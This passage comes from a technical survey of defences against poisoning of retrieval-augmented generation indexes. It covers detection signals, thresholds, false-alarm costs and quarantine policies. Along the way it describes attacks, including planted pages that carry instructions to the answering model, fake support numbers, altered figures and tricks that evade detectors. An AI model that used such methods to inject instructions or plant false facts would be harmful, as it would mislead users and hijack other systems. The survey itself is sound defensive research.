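The proof does not cover checking claims against other sources, because a document that plants a false fact has to state it, while an honest document on the same subject will usually state the true one. The attacker cannot remove that difference without giving up the attack, but the operator needs a trustworthy source to detect it. Where no other source covers the subject, as with Germain's hot dog ranking, true and false claims are equally unsupported, and this check cannot distinguish the two uploads.

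### Waiting to see what users ask

Pathak and Sharma get around the limit by looking at the questions users ask after the upload. Sentinels taken from old logs reflect past questions, but at ingestion nobody knows which future queries will retrieve a new document. If an airline uploads pages about changes to its loyalty scheme, many differently worded questions from passengers should soon retrieve them, whereas ten documents aimed at one question should appear for that question and few others.

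The detector looks for queries whose results consist largely of recent documents that few other queries retrieve. In a test on 300 attacks and 300 fresh honest uploads, it caught all the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The paper contrasts this 100% with the classifier's 4.2%, but the two tests may not be comparable. It does not report whether the 300 honest uploads were in the constructed positions where the classifier had failed. If they were ordinary uploads, the classifier could have told them from attacks at ingestion, without information about demand.

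The test also made detection easier than it would be in a live system. It used a fixed snapshot with a ready-made set of queries, so the detector could check at once which documents appeared for many queries. In a live system, a new honest document may at first appear for only one or two queries, just as a poisoned one does. The detector has to wait before it can treat this as suspicious, and some honest pages, such as a hospital's only page on overdoses of a rare drug, may never appear for more than a few queries.

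The attackers in the test also did not react to the detector. Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that the signal weakens when the targeted question is popular, when the documents arrive slowly or when the attacker generates fake demand. A question about an airline's support number is already popular, so the demand signal may give the least protection for the questions scammers would profit from most.

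Other query-based methods have done much worse than 100%. Li and colleagues' CoordGuard, which uses the query, separated poisoned results from clean ones with an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.74 across seven encoders. Thornton's QPD also missed many poisoned documents, though at a far stricter false-positive rate. A single query seems to help detection less than a count of how many other queries retrieve the same documents.

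That knowledge arrives only as people use the system. Pathak (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, calculated the minimum wait for a related case, a single hub document on a subject that is new to the index. The gate in this study adds sentinels as users ask about the subject. The number of queries E that retrieve the hub before the gate can reject it satisfies

$$E\ge m+\left\lceil\frac{\tau-c_0}{r}\right\rceil$$

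m is the number of queries the system needs to recognise a new subject, τ is the number of sentinels that must respond to the document, c₀ is the number that already do, and r is the number of further responses each new query adds. The brackets mean rounding up. With m = 5, τ = 14, c₀ = 0 and r = 1, at least 19 queries retrieve the document first. If the document gives a false phone number, some of the users who made those queries may already have called it.

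Faster software cannot shorten this wait, because the missing evidence is questions that nobody has asked yet. An operator could write sentinels for the subject in advance, but would have to foresee the subject. Pathak's assumptions rule out writing sentinels in advance.

### Checking who supplied a document

A document's source is another kind of evidence that embeddings do not contain. A publisher can sign a document digitally by attaching a code calculated from its contents with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing even one character of the document invalidates it. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a system for government agencies that refuses any document without a valid signature. The system therefore blocks an outsider's poisoned document even if it looks ordinary, because the outsider does not have the secret key needed to sign it.

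Signatures suit an index that takes its documents from a few known publishers, but they are little use for a crawl of the open web, where most pages have none. Trusting whole websites, as an alternative, does not protect against scams like Dark Sourcery.

A list of approved files is a simpler version of the same idea. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tests one on a system that answers questions about UK building rules. Without a defence, adding five false passages per question made the system give the attacker's value for 33 of 150 questions. Withholding the text of every document missing from the approved list caused no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions in the main configuration. Another defence compared answers with the evidence they cited, but it stopped attacks mostly by making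 the system refuse 69% to 80% of the poisoned queries.

The list works without judging what a document says, so the filter treats a genuine amendment to the building rules that nobody has listed yet exactly like a forged one. The system also builds a network of facts from each document as well as storing its text. In the test, wording from an unlisted amendment still reached the model through that network in 14 of 16 measurable cases. An operator therefore has to check the source before the software derives anything from the document.

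### Insiders who edit existing documents

Signatures and lists don't stop an attacker who already has permission to publish. An employee with a valid key can change one number in an existing document and sign the new version. Patil points out that such an attack then succeeds as often with signature checks alone as with no defence. Xu and colleagues therefore designed their system never to admit a document permanently based on its source alone.

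Such an edit also gets past most of the other checks. It needs no batch, so there is no burst to measure. The new version ranks for the same queries as the old one because its embedding hardly changes. When Patil changed a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500, the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. An alarm set to trigger at an embedding shift of 0.05 or more missed all 174 edits in the test.

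RAGShield therefore compares the numbers themselves. It extracts amounts and percentages from each document, identifies what each one refers to, and looks up the values other sources give for the same item. A second check flags official figures that change outside their usual season. US tax amounts, for example, normally change once a year. Patil tested RAGShield on 2,742 passages from five IRS publications, with 430 altered figures. It caught all of them, while a check based on embeddings missed 82%.

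The test favoured the system in two ways. Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two places, so a correct copy was always available for comparison. Patil had also refined the extraction rules on the same publications. In a separate test, attackers who knew how the system worked wrote the figures in unusual forms, and 31% of 139 attempts went undetected because the software did not recognise the number. Unless most of the sources for a figure are correct, the method will also treat the false value as the consensus.

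The false-positive rate is the largest gap in the evidence. Patil ran RAGShield on 100 clean encyclopedia passages and got no false alarms, but the passages contained no government figures, so there was nothing to compare. The tax publications yielded 2,205 figures under only 199 headings, or about 11 per heading. The publications are full of worked examples, so many of those figures must differ for legitimate reasons, and a strict comparison could flag a good number of them.

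Genuine changes can also look like poisoning. Tax figures change on known dates, but an airline can change its support number on any day. The first page with the new number will contradict every older page in the index that lists the old one, just as a scammer's page would.

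## Combining the signals and setting a threshold

No single check catches every kind of poisoned document, so operators usually run several and need a rule for turning the results into one decision. They can quarantine a document if any check flags it, or only if several do. They can also combine the results into a weighted score and quarantine documents that score above a threshold.

### Counting flags

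Suppose three checks each wrongly flag 1% of clean documents, and their errors are independent. As with the windows of a long document, the chance that at least one flags a clean document is

$$1-(1-0.01)^3=2.97\%$$

Real checks are rarely independent. The table compares the independent case with the two extremes, in which the checks either make all their errors on the same documents or never make an error on the same document.

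| Quarantine if | Independent errors | Same documents | Different documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any check flags it | 2.97% | 1% | 3% |
| At least two flag it | 0.03% | 1% | 0% |
| All three flag it | 0.0001% | 1% | 0% |

When any one signal is enough to raise a flag, the combined rate lies between the largest single rate and the sum of the rates, according to Leong (2026) in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*.

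Innocent documents often set off several checks for the same reason. A parts catalogue repeats words, its pages are near-copies, and their embeddings form a close group. Requiring two flags removes isolated false positives but does little to prevent the catalogue from being flagged. It also misses a poisoned document with only one suspicious feature, such as a fluent false page that ranks for one sensitive query.

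*WAInjectBench* (2025) tested both rules on text planted to mislead web agents, programs that operate websites for a user. It ran five detectors on 991 malicious texts and 2,707 clean ones. The best single detector caught 27.7% of the malicious texts and wrongly flagged 0.11% of the clean ones. The "any" rule caught 30.8% of the malicious texts but wrongly flagged 1.70% of the clean ones. That is about fifteen times the best single detector's false-positive rate, and almost exactly the sum of the five detectors' separate rates. A majority vote gave no false alarms but caught only 5.9% of the malicious texts, because two of the detectors caught nothing and the other three therefore all had to agree.

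An operator can keep the total false-positive rate within a limit under the "any" rule by making each check stricter. Dividing the limit by the number of checks works no matter how their errors overlap. With three checks and a 1% limit, each check is allowed a false-positive rate of 0.33%. Making the checks stricter lowers the recall of each one.

These limits hold only if the individual false-positive rates are right. RAGuard flags a text if it scores as unusual on any of three tests, and the tests' nominal false-positive rates add up to 10%. When Kumar and Sahaym ran their own version on four collections, it flagged 6.5% to 11.5% of the clean documents. The rate can exceed 10% because the thresholds were set using samples of at most 200 documents.

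### Learning the weights

A weighted score can combine signals that are each too weak to trigger a check on their own. Mohanty and colleagues chose TriShieldRAG's flag weights by hand, and one flag ended up determining the result in every case. Software can instead fit the weights to labelled examples, but the weights may then reflect peculiarities of those examples.

Kumar and Sahaym found this fault in a scorer of their own. Its inputs included document length, and the poisoned texts in their medical collection were much shorter than the clean ones. The scorer therefore learned to treat short texts as poisoned, and padding a text made it less likely to be flagged. After the poisoned texts were padded with shuffled words, which had also defeated TrustRAG's clustering, the scorer still ranked them above clean ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.953, but missed 98.6% of them at its chosen threshold.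 Removing the length input cut the miss rate to 2.6%.

### How SearchInject combines five inputs

*SearchInject*, published in November 2026, gives a full example of a learned score with a calibrated threshold, applied at query time. The search system finds 100 candidate pages, and the software calculates a risk score for each, skips pages above the threshold, and passes the first ten remaining pages to the model. Here "quarantine" means withholding a page for one query while keeping it in the index.

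The researchers used SciFact's scientific abstracts, with factual claims as queries. They made four kinds of planted page, each carrying an instruction to the model:

- A page with a stuffed title repeats the query's main words in the title and opening sentence.
- A doorway page opens with a summary written for the query, then gives the instruction.
- A near-copy keeps most of a relevant abstract and adds the instruction at the end.
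- A page with hidden metadata puts the query's words in fields that the search system indexes, and leaves the visible text fairly natural.

The score has three basic inputs and two products of them. An operator could compute only some of these at ingestion:

| Input | What it measures | Use at ingestion |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, r | How well the page matches the query according to the search system | Only with sentinel queries |
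| Search-abuse cues, a | Query words in the title and body, repetition, overlap with another source, unusual markup | Partly, since repetition, overlap and markup need no query |
| Instruction likelihood, i | Words, word pairs and short strings of characters typical of instructions | Yes |
| Interactions, ar and ir | Whether abuse cues or instructions appear on a page that is also relevant | Only with sentinel queries |

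Logistic regression, a standard method for learning weights from labelled examples, combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\beta_1 r+\beta_2 a+\beta_3 i+\beta_4 ar+\beta_5 ir)}}$$

The β values are the learned weights and b is a constant. The interaction terms give an instruction more weight on a page that the query is likely to retrieve. With illustrative weights of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 5 and b = −5, a page with a = 0.3 and i = 0.9 scores 0.98 for a query with relevance 0.9 and 0.38 for one with relevance 0.2.

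At ingestion, an operator could score each page against every sentinel query and keep the highest score. That would give each clean page many chances to exceed the threshold, as dividing a document into windows does, so the operator would have to choose a new threshold using those highest scores.

The researchers learned the weights on 655 queries and set the threshold on another 154. They picked the one that caught the most planted pages while quarantining at most 0.5% of clean placements, where a placement is one page appearing as a candidate for one query. That threshold, 0.973853, caught 80.4% of the planted pages and quarantined 0.498% of the clean placements.

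Training gave planted and clean pages equal total weight, as if half of all pages were planted, so a score of 0.97 does not mean a 97% chance that the page is planted. Even if the scores were accurate for that mixture, in a stream where one page in 1,000 is planted, a page at the threshold would have only about a 3.6% chance of being planted.

### What SearchInject blocked and what got through

The test used 300 new queries and new categories of instruction. The share of planted pages that reached the top ten fell from 94% to 16% with BM25, from 92% to 15% with a hybrid method, and from 85% to 14% with latent semantic analysis, an older way of comparing meaning. The test did not include a modern neural encoder. Clean search results hardly changed, with a standard measure of ranking quality falling by at most 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

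The researchers also tried the main signals separately. Averaged over the three search methods, the results were:

| Signals used | Planted pages in the top ten | Change in ranking quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search-abuse cues | 14% | −0.111 |
| Instruction likelihood | 42% | −0.007 |
| All five inputs | 15% | −0.001 |

Abuse cues alone blocked as many planted pages as the full score, but they lowered average ranking quality by almost a quarter. This is probably because relevant abstracts, like planted pages, tend to have the query's words in their titles and opening lines. Adding evidence of an instruction would help distinguish these abstracts from planted pages.

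This comparison does not prove that the interactions help. The researchers never tested a score with only r, a and i, and they tested the separate signals at different false-quarantine rates. The instruction detector's published setting flagged 0.08% of clean placements during calibration. If the comparison used that setting, a looser threshold might have lowered the 42%.

Some planted pages survived much more often than others. These are the shares that reached the top ten under BM25:

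| Page type | No defence | With SearchInject |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stuffed title | 100% | 8% |
| Doorway page | 100% | 23% |
| Near-copy | 76% | 20% |
| Hidden metadata | 100% | 12% |

Doorway pages and near-copies got through most easily relative to their starting rates. A near-copy is mostly a genuine abstract, so its wording contains little evidence that the score can use. The form of the instruction also mattered. Under the hybrid method, half of the pages with question-like requests about sentiment reached the top ten, compared with 27% of those with business-intelligence requests. An instruction that reads like ordinary text is harder to detect, as it was for the classifiers Biswas tested.

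All four page types appeared in the training data, so the test does not show how well the score would work on a fifth. The researchers also kept the planted pages fixed, and no attacker tried to rewrite them to evade the score. Doorway pages and near-copies would be the obvious ones to rewrite first.

A smaller test with two language models covered 104 cases in which a planted page had reached the top five. SearchInject removed the instruction from the model's context in 83 of them. But neither model clearly followed any of the instructions even without the defence, so the test could not show whether SearchInject prevents hijacked answers. The evidence covers only which pages reach the model.

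### Why the false-quarantine limit failed

On the 300 new queries, the same threshold wrongly quarantined 0.59% of clean placements with BM25, 0.62% with the hybrid method and 0.65% with latent semantic analysis. All three rates are above the 0.5% limit.

Chance may explain part of the excess. If the calibration used 100 candidates for each of the 154 queries, it covered about 15,400 placements, and the 0.498% came from about 77 false alarms. A count of that size typically varies by about nine between samples, or more when the same page appears for several queries. The new queries may also have differed from the calibration queries. The researchers could not separate the two causes.

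If a threshold is chosen so that the false-positive rate on the calibration data falls just inside the limit, the true rate is likely to exceed it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this practice with 1,000 artificial data sets and a 5% limit. About half of the resulting thresholds had true false-positive rates above 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the same data, did no better.

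Their remedy is to leave a margin. An operator sorts the scores of n clean documents from lowest to highest and uses the k-th score as the threshold. The chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds the limit α is then at most

$$v(k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{\,n-j}$$

The operator picks the smallest k for which v(k) is at most an acceptable risk δ, such as 5%. For a 0.5% limit and 10,000 clean documents, this allows 38 false alarms in the calibration sample instead of 50 (0.5% of 10,000). Allowing fewer false alarms requires a higher threshold, which somewhat lowers recall.

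The method also gives a minimum sample size:

$$n\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With both α and δ at 5%, the minimum is 59 clean documents. Lowering α to 0.5% raises the minimum to 598, and with exactly that many, the threshold must be the highest of their scores. The guarantee assumes that the documents are independent and resemble future arrivals, so 600 pages from one catalogue would not be a valid sample for a mixed index.

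### A five-signal detector that misses altered values

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, took a different approach, with weights chosen by hand. Their poison detector looks for five signals:

- phrases typical of instructions or contradictions
- odd formatting, such as many capitals or suspicious repetition
- a contradiction between the two halves of a document
- a contradiction between documents
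- an embedding far from the average of the retrieved documents

The first three need only the document, so they could run at ingestion. An operator could adapt the other two to compare a new document with its neighbours in the index. Giri and colleagues suggest screening a collection this way before indexing it, but they tested the system on retrieved documents.

The full system combines the detector's result P with two other measures. F is how strongly the documents support the model's answer, and C is how well the documents agree. The "Trust Index" is

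$$T=0.4F+0.35C+0.25(1-P)$$

The system rejects any document with T below 0.5. Since P has a weight of 0.25, it can lower T by at most 0.25, and good values of F and C can outweigh strong evidence of poisoning. The researchers therefore multiply T by a reduction factor when P exceeds 0.70. In their example, P is 0.9 and a factor of 0.733 reduces T from 0.59 to 0.43.

They tested parts of this formula on 100 cases, of which 15 were poisoned:

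| Parts used | Poisoned cases caught, of 15 | Clean cases flagged, of 85 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Poison detector only | 8 | 2 |
| Trust Index without the reduction factor | 2 | 0 |
| Trust Index with it | 6 | 0 |

Adding more evidence lowered recall, because support and agreement outweighed the poison signal. The first and last rows differ by only two cases in each column, too few to choose between them. The test also treats the five-signal poison detector as a single part, so it does not show what each signal contributes. The first row is the most relevant for ingestion, because F requires an answer, which does not exist yet at that stage.

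Recall depended heavily on the attack. The full system caught all 15 documents with planted instructions, 8 of 15 with an added contradiction, 3 of 15 with misleading qualifiers and none of 15 with altered names or numbers. An altered name or number leaves no unusual phrase or formatting, and the two halves of the document still agree, so none of the signals measures the change and reweighting them cannot help. The researchers tried 125 combinations of weights, and none improved on the original.

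On a separate set of 40 secure-coding rules, the system caught 7 of 12 altered values. But going by the published rates, it also flagged 17 of 68 clean cases, or 25%. Comparing the numbers themselves, as RAGShield does, is a more direct way to find such edits.

### A procedure for choosing a threshold

The operator sets the threshold using a target false-positive rate and a sample of clean documents from the index itself. The target depends partly on how many flagged documents staff can review. Thresholds set on other data transfer badly. When Biswas set ProtectAI-v2 to flag 1% of clean standalone prompts, it flagged 40% of clean emails and tables. Kumar and Sahaym found that TrustRAG's fixed thresholds removed 1.4% of clean documents from a medical collection and 66.5% from a financial one. The sample should go through the same extraction and splitting as new documents. A person should also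 check its highest-scoring documents, because undetected poisoned documents in the sample would raise the threshold.

Each main document type needs its own threshold. If an index is 95% articles and 5% catalogue pages, a single threshold that flags 0.2% of the articles and 16.2% of the catalogue pages flags 1% overall, which looks acceptable. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) shows the same problem in particle physics. It reports a measure of unusualness that should average 0.5 in each of six groups of data. With one shared calibration, the averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.66, while separate calibration kept all six at 0.5.

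*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves that calibrating each group separately can hold the average error below a chosen limit in every group, provided the groups do not overlap. For a 0.5% false-positive limit, its formula needs at least 199 clean documents of each type. With fewer, it sets the threshold so high that the check flags nothing. Tong and colleagues' stricter guarantee needs 598 per type. An operator with only 80 contracts would have to accept a higher limit, merge the contracts with a similar type or review flagged contracts by hand. The software should also not rely on labels that the uploader supplies, because an attacker could choose the type with the loosest threshold.

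Next, the operator fixes the thresholds and tests them on clean documents that were not used to choose them, preferably from different sources and a later period. This test should run all the checks together, since overlapping errors change the combined false-positive rate. Measuring recall requires planted documents, including reworded ones. The operator should measure both recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold that will be used in practice. Kumar and Sahaym found that 12 of 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning did not give a false-positive rate at that threshold. If the false-positive rate is too high and the operator adjusts the threshold on the same documents to lower it, those documents become calibration data and the operator needs a fresh test set.

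The thresholds will also go out of date as the incoming documents change. An operator can watch for this by comparing the distribution of recent scores with the distribution at calibration. Leong monitored a classifier of harmful prompts this way. The monitor raised false alarms on 4.3% of test streams at first, but on 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from a wider mix of sources. Recalibrating it on a representative mix reduced this to 2.6%. In a simulation, altered inputs had to make up about 20% of the stream before the monitor detected them at least 80% of the time, so five poisoned documents would not trigger it.

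The operator should therefore recalibrate on a schedule, after an alarm, and whenever a new source, encoder or extraction program comes into use. Each recalibration needs newly reviewed clean documents. If the software treated everything it had recently admitted as clean, an attacker could gradually raise the threshold by uploading many documents that score just below it.

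## What false alarms cost and what to do with a flagged document

Even with a well-chosen threshold, most flags can be wrong, because poisoned documents are so rare.

### Why most flags are wrong

When Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on Natural Questions, its false-positive rate of 1.8% and recall of 90.4% meant about 48,266 false alarms among 2.68 million clean documents and 452 correct flags among 500 poisoned ones. The share of flags that were right was therefore

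$$\frac{452}{452+48{,}266}=0.93\%$$

The false-positive rate has to fall for the flags to be much more reliable. Even catching all 500 poisoned documents would raise the share of flags that are correct only to 1.0%. For half the flags to be correct, there could be only 452 false alarms, a rate of 0.017%, or one clean document in 5,900. That is less than a hundredth of CleanBase's rate, and a threshold strict enough to reach it would probably miss more of the poisoned documents.

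Security researchers faced the same problem in intrusion detection, where software looks for break-ins among huge numbers of normal events. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that a useful detector needs a very low false alarm rate. He recalls that the data-mining detectors of that time failed because they couldn't get below about one false alarm per 1,000 normal events.

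The table shows what different rates would mean for reviewers of the Natural Questions collection if recall stayed at 90.4% and each review took two minutes. The two minutes are a guess, because none of the studies measured review time.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Flags that are right | Review time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.8% | 48,266 | 0.9% | 1,624 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,681 | 14% | 104 hours |
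| 0.017% | 452 | 50% | 30 hours |

At a 1.8% false-alarm rate, one full-time reviewer would need about 41 weeks to check the flagged documents. Reviewing each CleanBase group as a unit would shorten the work, since every group has at least three documents. An operator who checks only new arrivals has a smaller but permanent task. If 5,000 documents arrive each day, the same rate produces 90 false alarms a day, which take three hours to review, even when there are no attacks.

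### When blocking is worth the cost

Kumar and Sahaym apply a standard rule from decision theory to this choice. Let ρ be the cost of admitting a poisoned document divided by the cost of blocking an innocent one. If no review is possible, the operator should block a document when its probability p of being poisoned satisfies

$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

For a document that CleanBase flagged in the test above, p is 0.93%, so blocking makes sense only if ρ is at least 107. A false support number that leads callers to a fraudster might meet that condition, but a false claim about a film's release date probably would not.

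Operators can also review a flagged document instead of admitting or blocking it outright. Suppose the loss is 1 unit for wrongly blocking a document, 20 for admitting a poisoned one and 0.1 for reviewing one. The expected loss per flagged document is then 0.19 for admitting it, 0.99 for blocking it and 0.1 for reviewing it, so review is the best option. If the loss from admitting a poisoned document is only 5 units, the expected loss from admitting a flagged document falls to 0.05, and admitting them all is better than reviewing them. The example assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and that delay causes no loss.

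p is hard to know because it changes with the number of poisoned documents in the index. If there were ten times as many and the error rates stayed the same, 8.6% of the flags would be right, and if there were none, every flag would be wrong. Changing the costs may also have little effect when the score is learned. Kumar and Sahaym derived thresholds from costs for their own scorer, and this changed no decisions in 12 of 26 test settings. When nearly all scores lie close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold between those two groups changes few or no decisions.

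### Lost answers

A false alarm does the most direct harm when it removes a document that someone needs. This harm is easy to underestimate in tests because a language model can often answer from memory without the document.

*CamoDocs* (2026) reports a test that separates the two. It ran TrustRAG, a defence that filters retrieved documents, on HotpotQA and NeoQA with no attack. NeoQA is a collection about fictional events, which a model can't know about from training. The answering model was Llama-3.1-8B.

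| | HotpotQA | NeoQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers without any documents | 37.2% | 3.3% |
| Correct answers with all retrieved documents | 49.1% | 29.1% |
| Correct answers with TrustRAG | 43.7% | 5.8% |
| Retrieved documents that TrustRAG removed | 12.8% | 91.5% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed 90% of the benefit of retrieval. On HotpotQA, the loss was 5.4 percentage points, almost half of the 11.9 points that retrieval had added. TrustRAG also discards information that conflicts with the model's own knowledge, which may explain part of the loss on NeoQA's fictional material. Few ingestion checks would remove close to 91% of an index, so the NeoQA result is more useful as a reason to measure harm against the benefit of retrieval than as an estimate of how large the harm would be.

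*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) takes the opposite view, that dropping a few legitimate passages from a mostly legitimate set rarely changes the answer. Its filter had an average false-positive rate of 24% on clean search results and lowered accuracy by only 4% to 6%. Jin and colleagues make the same redundancy argument for CleanBase, and it is sound when several documents contain the answer.

CleanBase flags similar documents together, so when it wrongly removes a document, it may also remove the backup that states the same fact. If a check instead wrongly removed 1.8% of documents at random, a fact stated in one document would have a 1.8% chance of disappearing, and a fact stated in two documents only a 0.03% chance. Documents with similar wording can also contain different facts. For example, the pages for twelve sizes of bolt form a close group, but each may be the only source for its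 own measurements.

Aggressive thresholds can do far more harm. Sung and colleagues tried to catch poisoned documents that contained only four of a question's words. A strict limit on shared words cut the proportion of SciFact questions that retrieved one to 5.3%. But when no poisoned documents were present, the same limit lowered ranking quality from 0.465 to 0.082, which would make the search system nearly useless.

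### Waiting and reviewer fatigue

Quarantine also delays documents that reviewers later approve. Suppose a check flags 90 documents a day and the staff can review 60. After 30 days, 900 documents are waiting, and a newly flagged one will wait 15 days for review. If that document contains an airline's new support number, the system will keep giving passengers the old one until the review is done. None of the studies measured how long flagged documents wait for human review in a working index.

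Several language editions of Wikipedia hold edits for review with FlaggedRevs, software that shows readers the last approved version of a page while edits from new or anonymous users wait. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 editions and found that FlaggedRevs was very effective at keeping low-quality edits out of sight. It may have discouraged people without accounts, but its effects on the amount and quality of contributions were moderate at most. An index can likewise keep serving the approved version of a manual while a suspicious change waits for review. This doesn't work for a new document, which has no approved version to fall back on.

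Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also stop looking carefully. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of work on computer security teams, reports that analysts facing a steady stream of poor alerts silence whole categories, skim by severity or rely too much on the software's severity score. Attackers can use the resulting blind spots. Reviewers of flagged documents do similar work, but nobody seems to have measured their fatigue. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions added to detection rules to suppress false positives accumulate and persist, so an operator who exempts a website that triggers many false alarms should give the exemption an end date.

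### Who bears the false alarms

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups of writers. The best evidence of this comes from filters that remove low-quality text from AI training data. These filters have a different purpose from poison checks, but some use the same signals.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) ran one such filter on articles from American high school newspapers. It favoured writing from larger schools, cities, and areas with better-educated residents and more expensive homes. *AboutMe* (2024) tested ten filters, including rules about length and repeated text, on website creators' descriptions of themselves. The filters removed pages at different rates depending on topic and region, according to a summary in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). *Data Caricatures* (2025), which tested 16 filters on texts in African American Language, notes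 that the block list for C4, a widely used collection of web text, removes a disproportionate amount of this writing.

A perplexity filter could easily have the same fault, since it flags text that is improbable under a language model. No study of poison checks has compared false alarms by dialect, region or size of publisher. There is slightly more evidence about niche subjects. Pathak and Sharma's classifier flagged honest uploads more often when they were constructed to resemble niche material.

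Small publishers may also find errors harder to correct. A large news agency will probably notice that its articles are missing and know whom to call, while the owner of a local history site may never find out. Operators can check whether some publishers are wrongly flagged more often by calculating false-positive rates by publisher size, region, subject and document type.

### Provoking false alarms on purpose

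An attacker may want a check to flag honest documents. Kumar and Sahaym list this as a possible goal, along with making the system treat honest sources as unreliable. Two close imitations of an airline's contact page could make CleanBase flag the genuine page, as described earlier.

The closest experiments concern language models' safeguards. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrates attacks that exploit a safeguard's false positives to block legitimate requests. In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), planted documents trigger the answering model's safeguards, so it refuses ordinary questions. Retrieving more documents made that attack more successful. Neither paper tests the removal of honest documents from an index, and no measured case of it was found.

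The risk is still a good reason not to let software remove established pages automatically. When a new document causes an older, reviewed page to be flagged, the operator can quarantine the new document and keep the older page in use while a person reviews it. If the older page is itself poisoned, it will stay in use until that review is finished, so these reviews should come first in the queue.

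### Choosing a response

Deletion is the hardest response to reverse, and it destroys evidence that could help find related documents. It may not last, because a crawler can fetch the same page again the next day. Deletion suits documents that a person has confirmed as poisoned, provided the operator keeps a record of them.

Quarantine protects users just as well and is easy to undo. It is the natural default when a wrong answer could do serious harm, but only if someone reviews the quarantined documents.

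Lowering a flagged document's rank works poorly when the index has little else on the subject. In the earlier airline example, the page with the false support number had a similarity of 0.88, and the third-ranked page had 0.70. Subtracting 0.10 from the false page's score would leave it in the top three. Sung and colleagues tested a related method that moves documents down if they resemble others already chosen. It did not change the share of questions that retrieved a poisoned document. The method treats all documents alike, so this result is only indirect evidence about demoting flagged ones.

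The operator can also admit the document with a label such as "unverified source". FlaggedRevs shows readers the review status of a page, and a RAG system could do the same beside its citations. The information stays available, but the reader or the model has to discount it. Labelling the injected documents as untrusted did not protect TriShieldRAG once the attacker had evaded its ingest guard. A label is therefore a weak defence against a false phone number or drug dose, though it may be enough for a restaurant review.

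### Admitting documents for a limited time

Some operators can't make every document wait, for example because they index live news. *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, by Xu and colleagues, describes a system that admits a document at once but hides it if a check has not approved it by a deadline. It uses four main states:

| State | Can users retrieve it? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional | Yes | Becomes trusted if approved in time, otherwise hidden |
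| Hidden | No | Becomes trusted if approved late |
| Trusted | Yes | Stays available unless a later alert revokes it |
| Revoked | No | The operator can delete it |

A document that fails the check also disappears from results. Each document gets only one provisional period, so an attacker can't keep it visible by repeatedly restarting that period.

The system limits how long users can retrieve an unchecked document:

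$$E_u\le T_p+\delta_{\text{hide}}$$

Here E_u is how long the unchecked document is visible, T_p is the time allowed, and δ_hide is the delay before the search system applies the deadline. The limit holds even when the checking software falls behind, because a separate program enforces the deadline. When Xu and colleagues put deadlines in the same queue as the checks, a backlog of about five seconds stretched a one-second limit to about five seconds.

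In one database set-up, the delay δ_hide reached about 0.43 seconds in the slowest 5% of cases, adding over 40% to a one-second limit. Checking a separate record of each document's state at query time avoids most of this delay, but it can leave too few results. If the database returns ten candidates and six are hidden, only four remain for a top five. Fetching four times as many candidates as needed solved this in the tests, but it added work to each query.

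#### What the deadline achieved

The main test with real text used the newsgroup posts and poisoned passages described earlier. Xu and colleagues simulated a checker that made no mistakes, to isolate the effect of timing. They slowed the checker to create a backlog and counted how often the system retrieved poisoned passages. The median count over five runs was 49 with no checking, 34 with checking but no deadline, and 7 with a one-second deadline. Checking every document before admission reduced the count to zero.

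When the checker kept up, the count was 3 with or without the deadline. When it fell behind, the count rose with the time allowed, from 1 at 0.15 seconds to 14 at two seconds. The deadline therefore limits how long poison can do damage, but it doesn't make each poisoned result less harmful.

Clean documents appeared within 3 milliseconds under the deadline system. When they had to pass the check first, they took 0.62 seconds normally and 6.3 seconds under backlog. But under backlog, all six clean documents in every run of the deadline system reached the deadline unchecked and disappeared. Five of the six returned during the test, after a median gap of 5.3 seconds, and the sixth was still hidden when the test ended.

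Under backlog, a clean document admitted early was visible for one second, disappeared for 5.3 seconds, and returned at about 6.3 seconds, when it would have appeared if checked first. Early admission therefore gave clean documents about one extra second of visibility and exposed users to seven poisoned results. Most company indexes could easily wait six seconds to avoid that risk.

If checking takes hours, the choice becomes harder and the exposure grows. If passengers ask for an airline's support number 100 times an hour, the system could return a false page 100 times during a one-hour provisional period. The protocol allows a shorter period for riskier documents. An operator could give documents on sensitive subjects no provisional period at all and admit early only unflagged documents that are waiting for a slower check.

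#### When the checker is wrong

A deadline can't undo the mistake when a checker approves a poisoned passage. When Xu and colleagues made the simulated checker approve one, two or three poisoned passages, the median number of poisoned retrievals under backlog rose from 7 to 9, 13 and 15, respectively.

They then used their real detector's decisions. The detector had caught nearly all poison of the kind used to develop it, but very little of another kind. In a run of 300 documents, it wrongly approved 38 poisoned ones and wrongly refused 29 clean ones. Under both policies, all 38 poisoned documents were still visible at the end and the 29 clean ones were unavailable, although early admission had shown the clean ones briefly. The deadline guarantees a decision before long-term admission, but the quality of the index still depends on that decision.

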